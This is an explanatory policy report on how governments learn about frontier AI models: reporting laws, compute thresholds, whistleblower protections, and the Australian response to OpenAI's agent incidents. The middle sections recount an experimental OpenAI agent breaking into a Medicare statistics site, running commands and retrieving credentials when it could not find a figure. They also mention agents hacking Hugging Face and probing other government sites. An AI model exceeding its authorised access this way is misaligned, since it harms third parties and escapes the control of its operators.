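Several Chinese labs publish the weights of their models. Where a lab releases the pretrained version, anyone can run it on a text of their choice and calculate its log-perplexity, as Ivanov did with open-weight models. Outsiders can also use the same text for every model and divide by the number of characters, which gives a better comparison than OpenAI and Anthropic have so far allowed. They cannot do this for models whose weights a Chinese lab has not released.

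## What labs must tell governments

OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss curves voluntarily, and no US federal law would have required them to give the curves to the government. Labs have no federal duty to report that they are training a frontier model, how capable it is, or whether staff already use it. The White House relies on voluntary arrangements. California has a narrow reporting duty in force, and New York's starts on 1 January 2027. The European Union's rules mainly cover models that companies sell there.

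### The federal duty that lasted a year

The broadest American reporting duty came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies developing a powerful "dual-use foundation model", or intending to, had to keep the federal government informed about current and planned training. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

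The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Every model then on the market was, by outside estimates, below the main threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

The duty to report began when a company intended to train a model, so it applied even if the company never released the model. An official could in principle have learned about a large internal model before it existed. The first reports were due about 90 days after the order, in late January 2024. That September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on work planned for the following six months, but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first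 day in office.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the order still had a lasting effect, because it normalized treating frontier models as national-security assets that the government is entitled to see. But the legal power to see them ended with the order, and American states have replaced only part of it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,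 or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is the only duty now in force in the United States that specifically covers internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule set by the company. Three months is a long time by the standards of 2026. OpenAI's internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem eight days after its training began.

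Incidents have a shorter deadline. Any developer of a frontier model, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in to a foreign government's website that hurt no one, like the one by OpenAI's agent in Australia, would probably not qualify.

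The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation, roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a frontier model. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a lab can tell the state about a problem without disclosing it to rivals. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

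Both laws are at risk from the federal government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House has also proposed that Congress override such laws without creating a new regulator, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The proposal had not become law by 1 July, when AGORA collected its copy. If Congress cancelled the state duties without replacing them, no American authority would have a legal right to regular information about internal models.

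### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since labs plan their large runs in advance, the Commission can hear about a model well before customers do. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the criterion, so it reveals the size of the training run and little about what the model can do.

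Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Companies that follow a voluntary code of practice report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, and a death within ten. These duties began on 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, a far more serious penalty than California's.

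The EU's AI Act may not cover models that a lab uses only internally. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and its preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A lab that sold its other models in Europe but kept its strongest one for its own researchers could therefore argue that it did not have to tell the AI Office anything about that model.

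### The framework that few have read

The US government took up the question again in 2026, after Anthropic had decided that its Mythos model was too dangerous for general release. On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security. According to The Cairo Review, it created a voluntary 30-day process for labs to give the government access to a model before release, with classified tests and a promise of confidentiality. The order rejected any requirement for a licence or approval before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

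Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed it with selected technology companies and generally did not invite smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked Trump to release it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process in which the government gets priority access to models.

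The complaint about favouritism is plausible even if nobody intended to favour anyone. A company that has read the framework knows which models it covers and how long a review takes, and can plan a launch around that. A smaller competitor that hasn't read it has to guess, and risks annoying officials by releasing a model they wanted to test first. A wrong guess is worse for developers who publish their weights, because they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

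Secrecy is easier to justify for the tests. If the government published its questions about cyberattacks or pathogens, labs could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those risks do not apply to the rules about who is covered, what officials may do with a model, or when they must finish. The White House could publish the rules and keep the tests classified.

A dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 showed how unsettled the arrangement was. The government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 for general use, because it believed someone had found a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review cites reports that the warning came from Amazon Web Services, which supplies computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic said that the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions, and the government offered no public evidence. A supplier may therefore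 have told officials about a problem that the lab considered minor. The Cairo Review adds that several AI executives now reportedly think the government expects early access to major models, even though such access is voluntary under the order.

### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, together with Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check them too, and have an independent committee of its board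 oversee all this.

The accord has no compute threshold, and its controls start during training, so it avoids two of the gaps in the state and European laws. But the auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a report to the government, so officials could know that an audit took place without knowing what it found. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

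The accord had no dates until December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the steps listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

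It is also unclear how good the audits will be. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain if auditors had to be accredited. But her concern is reasonable, because a lab that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

The table compares the six instruments as they stood in early December 2026.

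| Instrument | Who reports | What, and to whom | How fast | Internal use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, from the planning stage | Training plans, security and test results, to the federal government | Ongoing; quarterly under the draft rule | Covered | Revoked January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26; some duties only above $500 million in revenue | Incidents and risk summaries, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger; summaries about every three months | Covered in summaries | Binding, in force |
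| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | Incidents and risk summaries, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours for incidents | As in California | Binding from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10^25 | Notification, documents on request and serious incidents, to the Commission | Two weeks for notification; incidents without undue delay | Mostly exempt | Binding, in force |
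| White House review framework | Labs that volunteer | Access to a model before release, to federal agencies | 30-day pathway | Details unpublished in September | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Audit results, to each company's own board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026; no date for results | Controls cover training | Voluntary |

### What a compute threshold misses

Legislators chose compute as a trigger because a lab can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. But the link between compute and capability has weakened. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish wrote on X that many had used far less, according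 to 机器之心.

One outsider's revised estimate shows how the error could arise. Pretraining compute is approximately

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, started a discussion of the disclosure on the forum LessWrong, and a commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, reconsidered earlier guesses about the Claude Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each, which gives 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10^26 operations. The new guess was 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 operations. The first figure is three times California's threshold and the second is below it. A regulator who relied on such estimates could not have told whether the law applied, and would have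 had to ask Anthropic.

SB 53 and New York's law both count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Suppose a lab spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 2 × 10^25 on further pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. No single stage reaches the 10^26 threshold, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model is covered. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figures include the training after pretraining. If they also include the training of any earlier model on which a new one was built, Anthropic's method matches California's, and most Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under that state's law. Anthropic would then have no duty under SB 53 to publish a risk assessment for them, to summarise the risks of using them internally or to report incidents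 involving them.

Anthropic as a company probably remains covered. Nesov points out that the statement concerned only "most" models, so the larger Mythos and Fable may have exceeded 10^26. Anthropic also publishes more than California requires, but a less forthcoming lab with equally efficient methods could stay below the threshold and legally tell the state nothing.

The European threshold of 10^25 operations probably covers many of the Claude models that fall outside California's definition, since a model at 7 × 10^25 operations uses seven times that amount. The EU's count is also broader, because it includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, such as text written by a large model to train a small one. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. Kaplan's statement gives only an upper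 limit, however, so some capable models may be below 10^25 as well.

As training methods improve, models below any fixed compute threshold will become more capable. Nesov guesses that techniques introduced in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive. A model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would then take 10^26, and another gain of the same size would reduce that to about 3 × 10^25. Counting operations also ignores numerical precision. Chips usually perform 8-bit calculations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so two runs on the same chips for the same time can differ twofold in operations. SB 53 partly allows for such problems by requiring California's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

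A law could instead apply to companies. In 2025 the policy writer Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier developers based on features of the whole business, such as its spending on AI research. California already uses revenue to decide which developers are large. If a law covered every advanced model that a large developer trains or uses, training a model more efficiently would no longer exempt it from disclosure. The law would still miss a small company with an unusually good method, so it could keep a compute threshold as a second trigger.

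### Whether officials can use what they learn

Some recipients of these reports are better equipped to understand them than others. California's Office of Emergency Services deals mostly with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It can receive a lab's summary, but SB 53 gives it no power to test the model to check the summary.

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements and has also evaluated Chinese ones. Its position within the government has been uncertain. The Cairo Review reports that the Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, but soon took it down.

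Britain's AI Security Institute began with more money than its American counterpart. The taskforce it grew out of received £100 million in 2023, while Congress allowed up to $10 million in the 2024 budget to set up the American institute. The British institute has tested many frontier models before release, but like the American institute, it depends on labs' consent, because British law gives it no right to demand a model.

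The work is also slow. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks at Anthropic alone. To study all six signatories of the accord at once, a government would need about 15 people with comparable skills, and they would have to start again as new models arrived. Labs compete with governments for those people and pay much more. If a government passes a reporting law without hiring such staff, its officials may understand the reports only after something has gone wrong.

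### Protection for employees who speak up

Companies decide what goes into their official reports, so employees are an important check on those reports. But employees may fear losing money or their jobs if they speak out. In May 2024 reporters revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. In June 2024 a group of current and former lab employees argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them came from legal activity.

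SB 53 protects an employee who reasonably believes that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The employee can report the danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and brief their directors every quarter on what it receives. Such briefings might have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023.

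But this protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and finds an alarming result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists, such as those made to Axios about unreleased models. It might have protected some of those sources if they had gone to the attorney general instead.

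New York's act has no equivalent section, though the state's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a channel for anonymous reports. In the US Senate, Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation in general as largely stalled.

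### Amodei's plan and its critics

Anthropic supported SB 53, but its chief executive soon wanted more than reporting. In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough", although they had seemed to be all that was politically possible. On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines federal legislation with five elements: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and government authority over the pace of frontier development.

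The last two elements go well beyond anything now in force. Under the speed limit, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training that it judged too risky. Both powers would depend on facts that today's laws barely cover. To enforce the wait, officials would need to know when a lab had finished a model, how much stronger it was than the previous one and what staff were using it for. Embedded evaluators, the third element, could supply those facts and so make the last two workable.

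Amodei opposes a general pause, arguing that it is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed, and says compliance should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with him on both points.

The plan met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*). Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to serve themselves, usually by hindering smaller competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing capture through "fear-mongering" and that state regulation was damaging start-ups.

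The charge has some force because of fixed costs. If evaluators, audits and security cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.04% for one earning $50 billion. A speed limit could also keep the labs in their current order, which would benefit the leader. But companies that capture a regulator normally seek protection from lawsuits and stricter state laws, and Amodei rejects both. A threshold that exempts small developers, as California's revenue test does for many duties, would remove much of the burden on start-ups. Sacks's description fits the secret review framework at least as well, since the administration showed it to large companies but not to most small ones.

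Like Sacks, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts Amodei because of Anthropic's self-interest, but he sees it as a reason for someone else to write the rules, not a reason to reject them. Writing about Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks the risks of an unregulated race are real, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

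Congress may soon have a chance to do so. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill. Stanton thinks the White House might resist one. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to make it law.

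## OpenAI's agent incidents and the Australian Medicare breach

On 10 September 2026 OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, to report that one of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into a Medicare statistics website in June. The agency does not appear to have noticed the intrusion itself, so the Australian government depended on a foreign company to discover and report it.

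### What the agent accessed

According to OpenAI's account, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. OpenAI expected the model to answer from published statistics. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and continued its search there.

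The model ran commands on the system, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records. The company also found activity by its agents at three other public bodies. The agents obtained technical records from the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales and survey totals from Victoria's health department. They tried and failed to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and the material they downloaded there seems to have been public.

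OpenAI's description of the Medicare breach changed over three weeks. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said a review had found no evidence of access to credentials. On 25 September, *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that OpenAI had described access to aggregate statistics and file names. OpenAI's fuller statement a few days later listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

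### From breach to announcement

In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs who knew what from these documents, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds dates from the *Guardian*. The table uses Australian time, but it was still 18 June in the United States when the breach happened.

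| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency |
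| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute find out |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and publishes its account |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appears before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney |
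| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review and announces a new AI safety regulator |

The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to record it, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia by email. Albanese announced the breach 14 days after that email.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*), and OpenAI broadly accepts this. But the government was slow too, as the agency took 12 days to ask for details after OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

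The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate", but described the company's later engagement as constructive. It also faulted the government, which had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether an incident caused by a company's own test was something new, so they did not consider the wider implications early.

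### What OpenAI had to report

No Australian law specifically required AI companies to report such incidents. The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would make little sense if such reporting were already required. Australia's general rules on data breaches mainly apply to the organisation that holds the data. Under the Privacy Act, for example, an organisation that loses personal information must notify the people affected if serious harm to them is likely. OpenAI did not run the Medicare portal, and the agent does not seem to have taken personal information. California's incident law probably did not apply either.

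OpenAI therefore relied on its own standard. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company did not think the activity at the Institute of Health and Welfare met its criterion for disclosure, because it "seemed consistent with public access". That may be fair for the downloads, but the same agents also tried to bypass the institute's controls. A government might want to hear about a failed attempt, just as aviation authorities want to hear about near misses.

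### Hugging Face and the published cases

OpenAI discovered the Australian breaches after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. Hugging Face announced the hack, and OpenAI confirmed its role five days later. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (2026) cites sources who said that OpenAI did not notice the hack for a week, well after the threat had been contained. The company then began reviewing its earlier training and testing records for other victims, and found the Australian cases in mid-August.

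By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Smalley and Greig mention two others from the summer that involved American agencies. In one, agents tried and failed to break into the Department of Education's website. In the other, agents copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without permission from the people training them.

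The table shows the delays that the known dates allow one to calculate.

| Incident | Until the developer knew | From then until it told the victim | From the event until publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| Three other Australian bodies, June | About 7 to 11 weeks | No known date | About 12 to 16 weeks |
| Hugging Face, July | About a week, according to unnamed sources | Hugging Face announced the hack first | No exact date; OpenAI confirmed it 5 days after Hugging Face |
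| OpenAI's published cases from May and June | No known dates | No known dates | At most 24 weeks |

The concentration of cases in May and June may reflect how OpenAI investigated them. Its review worked backwards from the July hack, and it might still have been investigating newer incidents in October. The agents' behaviour may also have improved after the hack, because OpenAI restricted their internet access. The number of cases alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

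In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the hack before OpenAI said anything. In the Medicare case, neither side seems to have known about the breach for several weeks, which secrecy cannot explain, and OpenAI then found out first.

### Not knowing, investigating and keeping quiet

More than half of the delay in notifying Australia of the Medicare breach passed before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI had to search records of billions of training and evaluation runs to find the breach, and it began searching only after the damage at Hugging Face was public. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Australia might have waited much longer for the notification email.

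A legal deadline that starts when a lab discovers an incident does not shorten the delay before discovery. It could even discourage a lab from searching old records, since each discovery would create a duty to report. Better monitoring is a more direct remedy. OpenAI says that its current systems would have detected the activity in Australia and alerted staff for urgent review, and that it now blocks live internet access in these research settings. Outsiders have not been able to test either claim, but an evaluator working inside the company could.

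OpenAI said it spent the next 29 days investigating because it wanted to give the Australian authorities a full account, but conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner". Some checking before a warning is reasonable, because a company that reported every suspicious record would send agencies many false alarms. But Services Australia could have examined its own systems while OpenAI continued investigating. The weakness in the portal, which the model had found while looking for skin-medicine statistics, also stayed open during that month, and someone intending harm could have found it too.

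Despite the wait, the email was wrong or incomplete about credentials. A short warning within a few days, followed by a detailed report, would have served Australia better and given OpenAI less reason to settle on conclusions that it later had to change.

There is less evidence that OpenAI decided to keep the breach from Australia. According to Bot Mutiny, Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the breach. That looks bad, but nothing published so far shows that Altman knew about it when they met. Sending the notice to a public inbox was careless, or perhaps a way to keep the matter small, but OpenAI did disclose in it that one of its models was responsible.

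OpenAI also said nothing in public until after Albanese had spoken. It had a good reason to wait, because announcing a weakness before the agency had fixed it could have attracted attackers. The tabled messages show that government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Public silence in those two weeks suited both sides, so it should not count against OpenAI in the same way as the month before.

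Anthropic more clearly chose to withhold information. In July it revealed that its agents had compromised the infrastructure of at least three organisations, but by late September it had not named them. This could be to spare the victims publicity they may not want. Withholding the names would be much harder to defend if any of the victims did not know they had been compromised.

### Whether honesty makes a lab look worse

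A lab that searches carefully and publishes what it finds will seem to have more dangerous agents than one that does neither. Suppose one lab has 20 incidents, finds 19 and publishes them all, while another has 40, finds 10 and publishes 5. The public sees almost four times as many incidents at the first lab, though the second had twice as many. Published incident counts are therefore a poor basis for ranking OpenAI against its rivals.

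The incentive to stay silent depends on the chance of exposure. If a scandal over a concealed breach would cost a company five times as much as prompt disclosure, concealment has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Exposure was close to certain for the Hugging Face hack, but it may have been unlikely for the Medicare breach, because Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing in almost 12 weeks.

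OpenAI apologised, and Kwon flew to Sydney to face a committee, although Altman stayed away, as Pearlman noted in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Labs with undiscovered or unpublished incidents faced no such hearing. But much of the official criticism concerned the delay and the clumsy email, and prompt disclosure would have avoided both. When Albanese announced the breach, he called it "obviously unacceptable", as Smalley and Greig report. After the apology, he described the company as constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach came out, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). In November he called the breach minor in terms of personal privacy, and OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident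 Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). On this evidence, disclosing an incident harms a lab, and delay makes the harm worse.

Australia's planned response could strengthen or weaken these incentives. Bot Mutiny describes six obligations the government is considering for AI companies, including rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. If every lab had to report incidents, a lab that disclosed its own would stand out less. But the accepted recommendations set no reporting rule or start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026), and the government does not plan to introduce legislation until 2027.

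Two of the recommendations are in tension. One is to explore protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what agencies may do with information that a company shares about a cyberattack. The other is to explore a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, because AI companies are too rich for fines to hurt them much.

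Such an offence would give labs a strong reason to monitor their agents, which was needed to shorten the longest part of the Medicare delay. But it would also mean that an incident report could be used as evidence against the company that filed it. The government could reduce this conflict by barring prosecutors from using reports filed promptly as evidence, and by making it a separate offence to fail to search for incidents or report them. It could also require labs to state how many agent runs they had reviewed, so that a long list of incidents from a thorough search would not look worse than a short list from a superficial one.

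Any such rule would have to bind companies whose models, records and staff are mostly abroad. The review recommends encouraging labs to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, partly to give the government more leverage over them. It also suggests exchanging staff with the labs, which might give officials contacts there before another warning arrives in a public inbox.

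## How the United States judges Chinese AI

Chinese labs have no duty to tell the US government about incidents like the break-in by OpenAI's agent, which OpenAI eventually disclosed to Australia. American officials therefore have to judge Chinese labs mostly from released models, chip sales, satellite images and intelligence. These estimates matter within the United States because American companies and politicians often cite Chinese progress as their reason for moving fast.

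### The DeepSeek surprise

On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with downloadable weights that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, lost 17% of its market value, or almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry.

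Much of what alarmed investors was already public, so their surprise came more from inattention than from Chinese secrecy. DeepSeek had shown a preview of its reasoning model, R1, in November 2024. On 26 December it published V3, the model from which it built R1, with a technical report that gave the design, the amount of training data and the number of chip-hours. Investors hardly reacted. Amodei wrote in late January that V3 should have made people take notice a month earlier, and that Anthropic "certainly did".

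Earlier beliefs made the shock worse. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead of China. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and many investors assumed that better models would always need more of Nvidia's best chips.

The most disputed number was the cost. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The company stated that this left out earlier research and experiments, but many commentators compared it with the entire budgets of American labs. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. Both figures could be right, because the $5.6 million covers only the chip time for a single successful run, not the purchase of the servers.

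Amodei argued that a simple extrapolation would have predicted V3. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 came roughly a year after the American models it resembled, and he counted its somewhat weaker performance as another factor of two, so the trend implied a cost about eight times lower. If one of those American models had cost $45 million, the trend would give $5.6 million for V3. Amodei made this argument after V3's release, and he had an interest in playing down a competitor. The trend also did not indicate who would build such a model at about that time, and he acknowledged that it was new for a Chinese company to be first.

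People drew different lessons from R1. Amodei wanted tighter export controls, arguing that an efficient lab would get further with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the controls and that this had to end.

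Others used R1 to argue for fewer rules and more speed. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day R1 came out, and David Sacks said R1 showed he had been right to do so. Altman promised to bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. In March OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing", and in the same submission asked for relief from state AI laws.

R1 was weak evidence for either policy. DeepSeek had trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules. The United States banned its sale to China in 2023. The model showed what a Chinese lab could do with chips it had been able to buy legally, so it could not settle whether the stricter rules were working.

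### Testing released models

The Trump administration told CAISI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says the centre must also assess how widely people adopt foreign AI, the state of international competition, and any security flaws or foreign influence in adversaries' systems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) uses the name CAISSI, so the centre seems to have been renamed.

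CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a model's apparent lag depends on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On its own set of nine benchmarks, CAISI (2026) found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one competition-level mathematics test. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

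The difference probably arose because DeepSeek could not have trained on the private test's questions, even by accident, and because scores on that test had not yet bunched near the maximum.

CAISI combines its results using a simpler version of the item response theory behind Epoch AI's and Anthropic's indexes. On its scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times better. On a task GPT-5.5 had an even chance of solving, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time.

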